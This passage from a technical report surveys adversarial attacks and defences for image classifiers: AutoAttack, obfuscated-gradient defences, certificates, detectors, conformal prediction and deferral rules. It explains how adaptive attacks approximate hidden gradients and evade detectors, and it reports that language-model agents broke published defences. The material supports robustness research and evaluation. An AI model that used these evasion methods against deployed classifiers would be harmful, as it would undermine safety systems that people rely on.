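The second loss matters because a network with very large raw scores is so confident that the ordinary loss becomes almost flat, which leaves PGD with almost no gradient to follow. Square Attack needs no gradients. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

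RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. An early version of RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, from late 2020, lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 44.04% robust accuracy, and the leader at the time had 65.87%. Four published defences had less than 1.5%.

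These scores apply only to the stated budget. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network design had a robust accuracy of 46.95% at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255, compared with 10% for random guessing.

Another weakness of a fixed test is that a developer can build a defence that happens to defeat those four attacks and no others. An adaptive attack avoids this because the attacker designs it after studying the defence. RobustBench's organisers consider such attacks valuable but too slow and too varied to standardise. Instead, they restrict the kinds of model they accept and welcome outside adaptive tests, especially when AutoAttack's own checks suggest that a score is too high. That caution seems justified, since *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of robustness testing, cites a newer attack that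 beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

The best-known failures are reported in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which examined nine defences accepted at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to resist white-box attacks, but none had a proof. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker, which left the model's errors in place. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, while keeping to the limits on the attacker that each defence's inventors had set.

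| How the defence spoils the gradient | How an adaptive attacker recovers it |
|---|---|
| It includes a step with no useful slope, such as rounding | Run the step as normal, but use the slope of a similar smooth function |
| It changes the input at random before classifying it | Average the gradient over many random changes |
| It passes the input through a long loop, so the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes | Rewrite the problem so that the search no longer has to go through the loop |

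Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before classification. A pixel at 128 can move up to 7 steps in either direction without changing its rounded value, but a slightly larger move changes that value by 16. The gradient of the rounding step is therefore zero almost everywhere, so PGD cannot use it to choose how to change the pixels. But the rounded picture looks much the same as the original, so the attacker can calculate the gradient as if rounding returned its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough for an attack that takes many steps.

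Against these attacks, accuracy fell to 0% for four of the seven defences and to 5% and 9% for two more. The seventh kept 55%. Athalye and colleagues argue that the idea behind it offers no protection, and that its accuracy held up because an imperfect implementation interfered with the ideal attack. The two defences that didn't hide their gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' defence kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 44% later measured with AutoAttack.

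Athalye and colleagues also describe signs that a defence is obscuring its gradient. One-step attacks may do better than multi-step ones, or attacks without access to the model's parameters may do better than attacks with it. Random guessing may find errors that PGD misses. The clearest sign is an attack that fails even with no limit on how much it can change the picture. It could replace the whole picture, so its failure means the attack is flawed.

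The same mistakes have continued. Diffusion purification uses an image generator to clean each input before classification. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that earlier testers had computed the defence's gradients incorrectly and sampled too few of its random outcomes. Once they corrected both errors, the defence's robustness collapsed, even when it took a majority vote over several cleaned copies. Another 2025 study found that TRADES can hide gradients under some training settings, so adversarial training doesn't guarantee an accurate robustness score.

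Adaptive attacks take expert time, which limits how many defences are properly tested and how many attackers can use such attacks. Software agents may ease both limits. Carlini and colleagues tested language-model agents on published defences in 2025. In Talluri's summary, one agent broke 75% of the defences written as tidy exercises but only 13% of those in researchers' real code, while another broke 54% and 21%, respectively. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do.

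### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

Papers often compare a robust model only with other robust models, which hides how much accuracy its users would lose. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. The best ordinary models score 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table compares the most robust RobustBench models with three others that their developers also tested with AutoAttack.

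| Images and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Most robust on RobustBench (Bunzel) | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Most robust on RobustBench (Bunzel) | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang, Li and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

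The most robust CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 percentage points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model. The gap is 12.2 points on ImageNet and about 21 points on CIFAR-100, where the most robust model still classifies fewer than half of the attacked images correctly.

The RobustBench leader on ImageNet is no longer the best model available. The billion-parameter model that Wang, Li and colleagues published in 2024 is almost nine points more robust and five points more accurate on clean images, but Bunzel's comparison doesn't include it. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues' 2025 model came within 0.31 points of the leader's robust accuracy and was about two points more accurate on clean images. The newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to whether newer models have overtaken its leaders.

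Comparing robust models with the best ordinary model also exaggerates the effect of the training, because the best ordinary models often have better designs. Bunzel therefore compared robust models with ordinary ones of exactly the same design where figures were available. The average loss was then 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, instead of 12.0 and 17.9. The larger figures still matter to someone choosing a product, because they could buy the best ordinary model.

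Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an ordinary model has clean accuracy A and gets every attacked input wrong, while a robust model has clean accuracy C and robust accuracy R. If all errors cost the same, the two models do equally well when attacks make up this share of the inputs:

p = (A − C) / (A − C + R)

The threshold p is 7.3% for the leading CIFAR-10 model, 16.4% for the leading ImageNet model, and 9.1% for Wang, Li and colleagues' model. Few products face attacks on that scale. But if an error under attack does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, the CIFAR-10 threshold drops to 0.8%. Raff and colleagues' version of this calculation favored robust models more, because it assumed that they perform as well on attacked inputs as on clean ones.

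Robust accuracy is also an average over test images. A score of 75.28% means AutoAttack succeeded on about a quarter of the images, and an attacker who can choose the starting image can pick one from that quarter.

The scores are weak evidence of how well a model resists other kinds of change. Wang, Li and colleagues trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, and some protection carried over to other types: their model kept 70.4% accuracy under an ℓ2 budget of 2 and 46.7% under an ℓ1 budget of 75. In a harsher test that Talluri cites, Dai and colleagues attacked 16 models with nine types of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could use whichever attack worked best, the models did worse than random guessing.

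Robust training also affects confidence. Salvatore and colleagues report that robust CIFAR-10 networks are typically 60% to 70% confident in their correct answers, while ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident. A product that sends every answer below 90% confidence to a person would need a new threshold after switching to a robust model.

A developer who worries more about sensor noise than attackers can train a model against random changes instead of worst-case ones. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models on worst-case robustness and on the chance that an answer survives a random change. Training against random changes preserved more clean accuracy than adversarial training but gave less protection against attacks. Adversarial training usually improved both kinds of robustness.

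### Why the scores may never reach 100%

Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of CIFAR-10 networks of different sizes, on different amounts and qualities of generated data, and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Reaching that level would take roughly 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors available in 2024. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the largest network they trained, and better algorithms could change the slope, but they suggest that scaling up current methods won't solve the problem.

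Some of the remaining errors may occur because the attack changed the image so much that its original label no longer fits. AutoAttack fooled the team's best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions, and the team judged from their answers that 727 no longer clearly matched their original labels. In 39% of those, most of the labellers chose the same wrong label as the network, for example because a horse now looked like another animal. If people labelled all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.5%, close to the level where the curves flatten.

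These altered pictures fail the condition that the right answer must stay the same. Attacks on an ordinary network at 8/255 seldom produce such pictures. But a highly robust network has learned to ignore many of the patterns that people don't see, so an attack on it is more likely to alter the visible object. Without the 727 disputed images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

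The match between the two 90% figures is less impressive than it looks, because the sample was only three people from the research team and nobody checked the images that the network classified correctly. Still, the result shows that 100% robust accuracy is the wrong target for this test.

### A guarantee made from noise

Testing a model with attacks gives only an upper limit on its robust accuracy, while a certificate gives a lower limit by proving that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the model's answer. Randomized smoothing can produce certificates for large networks, and Talluri credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing it for the ℓ2 norm in 2019.

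Randomized smoothing makes many copies of the input and adds random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the answer. The developer normally trains the classifier on noisy images too, since one trained only on clean images would do badly on them.

Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. The answer cannot change for any perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

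R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)]

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area under the curve to its left. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

The formula for R follows from treating the noisy copies as a cloud around the input. An attacker who moves the input by a distance r moves the whole cloud by r/σ standard deviations. If r is small, the old and new clouds overlap so much that most votes must stay the same. In the worst case, the classifier's boundaries are flat and at right angles to the move. The winner's share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ), and the runner-up's share rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). Setting these equal and solving for r gives R. The argument depends only on the classifier's votes, so it works for a network of any size or design.

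With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. Spread evenly over a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation of this size would change each colour value by 1.16/√150,528, or 0.003 of its range, which is about three-quarters of one grey level. Changing every value by a full grey level (size 1.52) or turning one pixel from black to white (size 1.73) would fall outside the certificate, and a sticker on a road sign changes thousands of pixels.

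The developer can enlarge the radius by adding more noise. Doubling σ doubles R if the votes stay the same, but noisier pictures are harder to classify, so the votes become less one-sided and more of the answers are wrong. Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from a sample and allows for sampling error. Suppose the developer runs the network on 100,000 noisy copies to certify one picture, and all of them receive the same label. At 99.9% confidence, this proves only that pA is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 1.9 when σ is 0.5.

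A certificate guarantees that small changes to the input won't change the answer, but the answer may still be wrong. If the smoothed classifier mistakes a STOP sign for a speed limit sign, the method can certify that mistake. Each certificate applies to only one input and one norm. It doesn't cover a rotated sign, a different camera angle, a patch, or the software that acts on the answer. With a sampled estimate, there is also a small chance, 0.1% in the example above, that the bound is wrong.

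Other certification methods avoid random sampling by calculating how much each layer's output could change. These proofs depend on correct software, and Talluri cites a test by He and colleagues that found bugs in three established verification programs. A certificate is most useful to a product's users when attackers can make only small digital changes, and it gives little assurance against attacks that use printed material.

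### Robust models still sort images differently from people

A model that resisted small changes because it categorized images as people do would be easier to trust with unusual inputs. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether four robust ImageNet classifiers categorize images this way. They searched for pictures that one classifier would label with high confidence as a lion, for example, and another with high confidence as a race car. They used an image generator to keep the pictures from turning into meaningless static.

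The search needed no gradients. In each round, it generated 22 candidate pictures, scored them by the two classifiers' confidence, and shifted towards the better ones. It ran for up to 500 rounds, or at most 11,000 pictures per search. An attacker could test that many against a product that returns confidence scores and doesn't limit queries.

The team kept 1,008 pictures, covering every pairing of the four classifiers. Sixty people recruited online each saw 168 of them and chose between the two labels the classifiers had disagreed on. Ten people judged each picture. On pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier, each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. The classifiers did no better than chance even on pictures where all ten people agreed. A person's answer matched the majority choice of the other nine viewers 85.0%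 to 86.8% of the time.

Two classifiers gave opposite answers for each picture, so every human choice matched exactly one of them, and the average across the four classifiers had to be 50%. The finding is that none of the four matched human choices much more often than the others. If one had sorted images as people do, it could have scored about 86% while the others scored much less.

Reznik and colleagues made a more telling comparison by showing the same pictures to 17 other robust classifiers, which the search had not targeted. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The way the search paired the models can't explain this 14-point gap, although the pictures were still unusual, having been chosen because robust classifiers disagreed about them. Among the 17, models with higher robust accuracy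 didn't agree more closely with people, but with so few models only a strong relationship would have been visible.

These results are consistent with the robustness scores, because adversarial training controls a model's answers only within a small distance of real photographs, and the generated pictures lay well outside it. Close to real photographs, robust models do seem to have become more like human vision. Bartoldson and colleagues found that some perturbations that fooled the network also fooled people. Salvatore and colleagues found something similar in the images they had made from random noise. The images made with an ordinary network still looked like noise, but in a few classes of those made with the most robust networks, the researchers could make out a horse, a dog or a deer.

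An attacker who isn't limited to small changes can therefore still look for a picture that people and a robust model read differently.

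## Systems that detect attacks or decline to answer

A system can set some inputs aside for a person or a fallback instead of acting on the model's answer. If those include most of the inputs the model gets wrong, few errors will do harm. The simplest rule is to answer only when the confidence score is above a threshold.

### The confidence threshold

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best threshold for character-reading machines in the 1950s. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, an abstention costs d, and a right answer costs nothing. If the model's top answer has probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the system should answer when

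p ≥ 1 − d

If sending an input to a person costs a tenth as much as an error, the threshold is 0.9.

Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of inputs that the system answers, and normally lowers the error rate among those answers. In an invented example, a calibrated model assigns a confidence of 0.99 to 700 of 1,000 inputs, 0.85 to 200 and 0.60 to 100. It therefore makes 7, 30 and 40 errors in the three groups.

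| Threshold | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Total cost if d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 7.7% | 77 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 4.1% | 47 |
| 0.9 | 70% | 1.0% | 37 |
| 0.995 | 0% | No answers | 100 |

Chow's rule assumes that p is the real probability of being right. On an attacked input it isn't, because the attacker can choose the confidence score as well as the label. The attack that Carlini and Wagner (2017) used in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* searches for the image x′ that minimises

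‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(max over i ≠ t of Z_i − Z_t, −κ)

Here x is the original image, Z_i is the raw score that x′ gets for label i, t is the label the attacker wants, and c sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed. The second term stops falling once the score for t exceeds every other label's score by κ. With κ = 0, the image only just gets the wrong label. With κ = 10 and ten possible labels, a successful attack gives the wrong label at least 99.96% confidence but usually requires a slightly larger change.

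In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) found that a confidence threshold does little to protect an ordinary network. They set the threshold to reject at most 1% of the unaltered images that the network had classified correctly, then altered images to maximise its confidence in any wrong label. They calculated the error rate as the number of images for which a wrong answer passed the threshold, divided by the number for which any version, altered or not, could pass. The rate was 100% on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Stricter thresholds, which rejected up to 5% of the correctly classified images, improved their test results only slightly.

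### Detectors and attackers who know about them

A detector looks for signs of an attack other than low confidence. Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers. Some used a second network trained to recognise attacks, while others looked for unusual statistics or blurred the image first. Six of the ten were much less effective than their inventors had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know the detector was there. When Carlini and Wagner designed an attack for each detector, they defeated all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and the other two made attacks harder only on simple images.

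One of the detectors added an eleventh label, "attack", to a network that read handwritten digits. It caught 98.5% of attacks computed on the original ten-label network. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack method on the eleven-label network and succeeded every time. The average change to the image, measured in the ℓ2 norm, rose by only 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26.

Another detector left the classifier alone and used a separate network, whose score Z_D was positive when it judged an image to be an attack. Carlini and Wagner treated the two networks as one classifier with eleven scores. The first ten were the classifier's own, and the eleventh was

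(Z_D + 1) · max over j of Z_j

The combined classifier answers "attack" if Z_D is positive, because the eleventh score is then the largest, and answers with a digit if Z_D is negative. An attacker therefore only has to give the chosen digit the highest score. The standard attack already does this, and it again succeeded every time. An attacker can follow the gradient of a neural-network detector just as they can follow the classifier's.

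On CIFAR-10, these two detectors did badly even against an attacker who was not trying to evade them. When set to catch 70% of attacks, they rejected 40% of ordinary images.

### Detection is about half as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if computing time doesn't matter, the best possible detector of altered pictures can handle perturbations at most twice as large as the best possible classifier that identifies what they originally showed.

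In the theorem, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the unaltered image correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or labels it correctly. Given such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, return that label.
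2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 for an input that it accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most ε/2. The original is then within ε/2 of the altered image, and the detector accepts the original, so the search will find at least one accepted image. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. The detector is robust at that distance, so its label must be correct.

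Conversely, a developer can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. If an attacker moves an image by up to ε, some point lies within ε/2 of both the original and the altered image, and the classifier labels that point correctly. A wrong label on the altered image would therefore conflict with that point's label and cause a rejection. However, the detector also rejects unaltered images on which the classifier isn't robust, so its clean accuracy is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

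Neither construction is practical, because there are up to about 10^2,931 other pictures to search within 4/255 of a CIFAR-10 picture. The theorem is useful for checking published claims, because if a detector works at 8/255 as claimed, there must be a classifier, however slow, that works equally well at 4/255. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. The table shows four claims.

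| Images | Detector's claimed robust accuracy | Budget for the implied classifier | Best real classifier at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | At least 75% at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9 | 1.45 | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | At least 81% at 20/255 | 10/255 | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | At least 66% at 8/255 | 4/255 | 79% |
| ImageNet | At least 76% at 10/255 | 5/255 | 30% |

Classifiers have improved since then, but the second claim still looks too strong. It implies 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, while the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench reaches about 75% at the smaller budget of 8/255. The third claim passes the check, so it is plausible but unconfirmed. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and later researchers broke several with adaptive ones.

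The claims made for these detectors would be less surprising if slow classifiers could be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr can't rule this out, but argues that a shortage of data limits robustness more than a shortage of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues later showed that using more computation in training does help. However, the classifier in the theorem uses its extra computation only when it answers, and nobody has shown that this would produce such large gains.

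Certified defences fit the factor of two closely. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a separately developed detector had 37% at 8/255. The theorem doesn't cover patches, because a patch is usually measured by the number of adjoining pixels it changes, and under that measure two steps of ε/2 can add up to more than ε.

### Training a model to be unsure

A threshold would work better if the model's confidence fell as an input moved away from real data. Standard adversarial training does the opposite, since it rewards confident answers on altered images. Stutz and colleagues instead trained networks to become less certain as the perturbation grew. For an altered image with true label y and K possible labels, the network's target for label k is

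target(k) = λ · [k = y] + (1 − λ)/K, where λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^10

The bracket [k = y] equals 1 for the true label and 0 for the others. With ten labels, the target for the true label is 1 for an unaltered image, 0.41 if the perturbation uses a tenth of the budget, and 0.10 at half the budget, the same as for every other label. The attack used during training searches for the perturbation that produces the most confident wrong answer, so training exposes the network to the kind of input that would get past a threshold.

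The table gives error rates after each network has rejected its low-confidence inputs. Both trained defences learned only from ℓ∞ attacks within a budget of 0.03, about 8/255.

| Images | Training | Unaltered images | ℓ∞ budget 0.03 | ℓ∞ budget 0.06 | ℓ2 budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Ordinary | 2.6% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 2.5% | 56.0% | 88.4% | 99.4% |
| SVHN | Low-confidence | 2.1% | 39.1% | 53.1% | 29.0% |
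| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 7.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 15.5% | 62.7% | 93.7% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Low-confidence | 6.7% | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% |

The method's main advantage is against attacks that the network wasn't trained on, such as those with an ℓ2 budget. It also rejected every image in a test that started from random noise; Hein and colleagues had found ordinary networks to be overconfident on such inputs. It hardly reduced accuracy on unaltered images. Against the attack used in training, however, it did slightly worse on CIFAR-10 than adversarial training, and a larger network trained with TRADES did much better, with an error rate of 43.5%.

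The true error rates may be higher. On SVHN, the best single run of any attack fooled the low-confidence network on 23.6% of images, but Stutz and colleagues reached 39.1% by combining 84 runs of seven attacks. For the adversarially trained network, one run came within four points of the combined total. Because combining runs revealed many more errors in the low-confidence network, a more persistent attacker would probably find still more.

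### A contest about confident mistakes

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that would judge a system only by its confident mistakes. A defender submits a program that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers get the full program and may submit any picture, with no limit on the perturbation. If a human panel unanimously agrees that a picture shows a bird and the program answers "bicycle", the defence loses. A defence that survives for 90 days wins the main prize.

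A program isn't penalized for abstaining on an attacker's picture. To prevent it from abstaining on everything, the rules require it to answer at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures, and those answers must be correct. Requiring the panel to be unanimous also removes the problem of large perturbations that change the correct label, because ambiguous pictures don't count.

Failing a defense for a single error makes sense when an attacker can find one bad input and reuse it. But the contest allows much more abstention than most products could. A mail filter that set aside 20% of ordinary messages would be useless to most people, and a driver-assistance system can't abstain for long while the car is moving. Brown and colleagues were testing whether a model could avoid confident mistakes at all, on a task with only two easy labels.

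### Returning a set of labels

A system can return a set of all the labels that remain plausible, rather than a single answer or none. Conformal prediction builds these sets so that they contain the true label at a stated rate, such as 90%, whichever model scored the labels.

Suppose a developer has 999 labelled road-sign pictures that the model didn't train on. The developer records the confidence the model gives to each picture's true label, sorts the 999 values, and takes the 100th lowest, say 0.07, as the threshold. For a new picture, the system returns every label with a confidence of at least 0.07. If the new picture comes from the same source as the others, its true label's confidence is equally likely to fall at any of 1,000 places in the sorted list. In 900 of those places it is above the threshold, so the system has a 90% chance of including the true label.

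A picture scored at 0.94 for STOP, 0.05 for Yield and 0.01 for Speed Limit 80 would get the set {STOP}. One scored at 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 would get all three labels. The system can treat a set with several labels as an abstention or show it to a user. The 90% coverage is an average over all pictures, so coverage can be much lower for a rare type of sign.

An attacked picture doesn't come from the same source as the calibration pictures, so the guarantee no longer applies. In CIFAR-10 tests in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025), very small perturbations reduced the coverage of ordinary prediction sets from 90% to nearly zero. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) credits Gendler and colleagues with first demonstrating the failure under ℓ2 attacks and proposing a fix based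 on randomized smoothing.

Robust conformal prediction preserves the guarantee by enlarging the set to allow for the worst change the attacker could have made. For each label, the system calculates the highest score the unaltered picture could have had if the attacker changed it by at most ε, and includes the label if that score reaches the threshold. If no permitted change can move a score by more than 0.03, the threshold of 0.07 effectively drops to 0.04, and the set {STOP} becomes {STOP, Yield}.

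### How the sets grow with the budget

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski tested two robust methods on CIFAR-10 pictures: CAS, an earlier method, and BinCP, their own. The table shows the average number of labels, out of ten, that each method returned.

| ℓ2 budget | BinCP, 90% coverage | CAS, 90% coverage | BinCP, 95% coverage | CAS, 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2.43 | 2.77 | 3.29 | 4.00 |
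| 0.25 | 2.84 | 3.27 | 3.81 | 4.85 |
| 0.50 | 3.52 | 4.22 | 4.51 | 6.44 |
| 0.75 | 4.29 | 5.71 | 5.32 | 9.29 |

Even the largest of these budgets is modest, at less than half the ℓ2 change of 1.74 that the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. Adding less noise during smoothing gives smaller sets at low budgets but fails sooner as the budget grows. With a noise level of 0.12 instead of 0.5, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski got sets averaging 1.48 labels at a budget of 0.06. In a related test with a different scoring rule, the same noise level produced sets containing all ten labels at budgets of 0.37 and above.

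The growth is easiest to calculate for a method that Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) describe in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each picture once and runs the model once. To guarantee 90% coverage against an ℓ2 budget of r, the developer has to calibrate for a higher coverage on noisy but unattacked pictures:

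required coverage = Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + r/σ)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, as in the smoothing certificate. With σ = 0.5, the required coverage is 96.3% for a budget of 0.25, 98.9% for 0.50 and 99.7% for 0.75. To reach this coverage, the sets have to include labels to which the model assigns very low probability.

This method processed 5,000 ImageNet pictures in about 3 minutes, compared with almost 6 hours for a smoothing method that gave sets of similar size. The tradeoff is that its guarantee holds only on average over the random noise. An attacker can defeat the guarantee if the noise is fixed, and if the noise is redrawn each time, the same picture can produce quite different sets.

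Sets grow faster when there are more labels. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) used networks built so that a small input change can cause only a limited output change. With 1,000 ImageNet labels and an ℓ2 budget of 0.02, the paper's sets had 111 labels on average, while CAS returned all 1,000. That budget would let an attacker change a single colour value in the picture by five of its 255 steps. The paper's sets were also larger than necessary, since they contained the true label 97.4% of the time when the target was 90%.

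Zargarbashi and colleagues found that their one-sample method gave smaller sets than the Lipschitz method on CIFAR-10 at small budgets. They also warn against judging any method by its average set size. If half the ImageNet sets contain one label and the other half contain all 1,000, the average is about 500, but the system gives a definite answer half the time and abstains the other half. A method that always returns 100 labels has a much lower average but is useless. Zargarbashi and colleagues therefore also report how many sets have fewer than five labels.

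The sets can also become useless when the budget covers drift in the whole population of inputs instead of a change to one image. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), a method designed for such drift returned all 1,000 ImageNet labels in 6% of trials at a radius of 0.03. That radius isn't comparable with the ℓ2 budgets above.

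A developer who needs small sets can keep the ordinary ones and calculate how far an attack could lower their coverage. Massena and colleagues do this with separate labelled pictures, and their bounds hold for every attack budget at once. They also found a subtle mathematical mistake in two earlier guarantees of this kind. Earlier methods for building robust sets didn't account for the error in estimating scores from a limited number of noisy copies. When this was corrected, one well-known method returned every label every time.

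An attacker may also only want to make the prediction sets useless. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents an attack that makes the set as large as possible. The true label may still be in it, so the coverage guarantee can hold while the system stops giving useful answers. Thresholds and detectors have a similar weakness, because an attacker may only want the system to reject an input. Tramèr's definition of robustness counts every rejected attack as a success for the defender, but a rejection would satisfy someone who wants to delay a rival's insurance claims.

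### Choosing between the model and a person

A confidence threshold takes no account of whether the person who receives a rejected input will do any better. Learning to defer trains a rule to make that comparison. For input x, the rule should send the case to a person when

P(person is wrong | x) + c < P(model is wrong | x)

where c is the cost of the person's time, measured in errors. If the model has a 5% chance of being wrong, the person has a 2% chance and c is 0.01, the case goes to the person. If the person's chance of error is 10%, the model should keep the case even though it is unsure. When the left-hand side is the same for every input, this becomes Chow's rule.

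The deferral rule is usually another trained model, so an attacker can target it directly. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) studies systems in which the model and the experts are already in place and the developer trains only the rule. It introduces an untargeted attack, which sends cases to the wrong decision-maker, and a targeted attack, which sends them to one the attacker chooses. Both attacks seriously reduced the performance of existing systems, but a new training method, SARD, kept performance high against them. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a later study of systems that train the model and the rule together.

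An attack on the rule can succeed without changing the model's answer. Suppose an insurer's model wrongly approves a certain type of inflated claim, and the rule has learned to send such claims to an investigator. A dishonest clinic only needs to change the scan enough for the rule to leave the claim with the model. The clinic could also push thousands of ordinary claims towards the investigators, leaving them less time for each one. Nasr and colleagues' attack on Gmail similarly exploited the program that chose a scanner for each file.

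### Why most alarms are false

Even a detector that meets its stated accuracy can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector catches 90% of attacks but also flags 1% of ordinary inputs. It would flag 90 attacks and 9,999 ordinary inputs.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
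| Ordinary inputs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about one in 112. In general, if a share π of inputs are attacks, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

Catching every attack would barely help, since only 100 of 10,099 alarms would be real. Reducing false alarms would help much more, but for half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one ordinary input in 11,110. On the same traffic, the CIFAR-10 detectors that caught 70% of attacks at a 40% false-alarm rate would raise about 400,000 alarms to catch 70 attacks.

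Whether 10,089 alarms are too many depends on how they are handled. At one minute each, a person would need 168 hours to check them. If a check costs $1 and the reviewer recognises every attack, which real reviewers don't, checking saves money only if each attack would have done more than about $112 of damage. Checking may therefore be worthwhile for bank transfers but not for spam. If an alarm only sends a file to a slower automatic scanner, handling it may cost a fraction of a cent.

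Some false alarms are also useful, because an input flagged for low confidence may be an unaltered image that the model has misclassified. Checking it prevents an ordinary error. In Stutz and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, rejecting low-confidence inputs lowered the low-confidence network's error rate on unaltered images from 10.1% to 6.7%.

The figures also change when attackers respond. If they discover a method that works and send 10,000 adversarial inputs instead of 100, the same detector raises 18,900 alarms, and nearly half are real. If they instead learn to evade the detector, so that it catches only 10 of the original 100, the number of alarms falls from 10,089 to 10,009, a change the operator would be unlikely to notice.

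## Showing users confidence scores and explanations

When a system answers instead of abstaining, the user has to decide whether to accept the answer. Many interfaces show a confidence score or an explanation to help, but both usually come from the model the attacker is trying to fool.

### Why a calibrated score can still mislead

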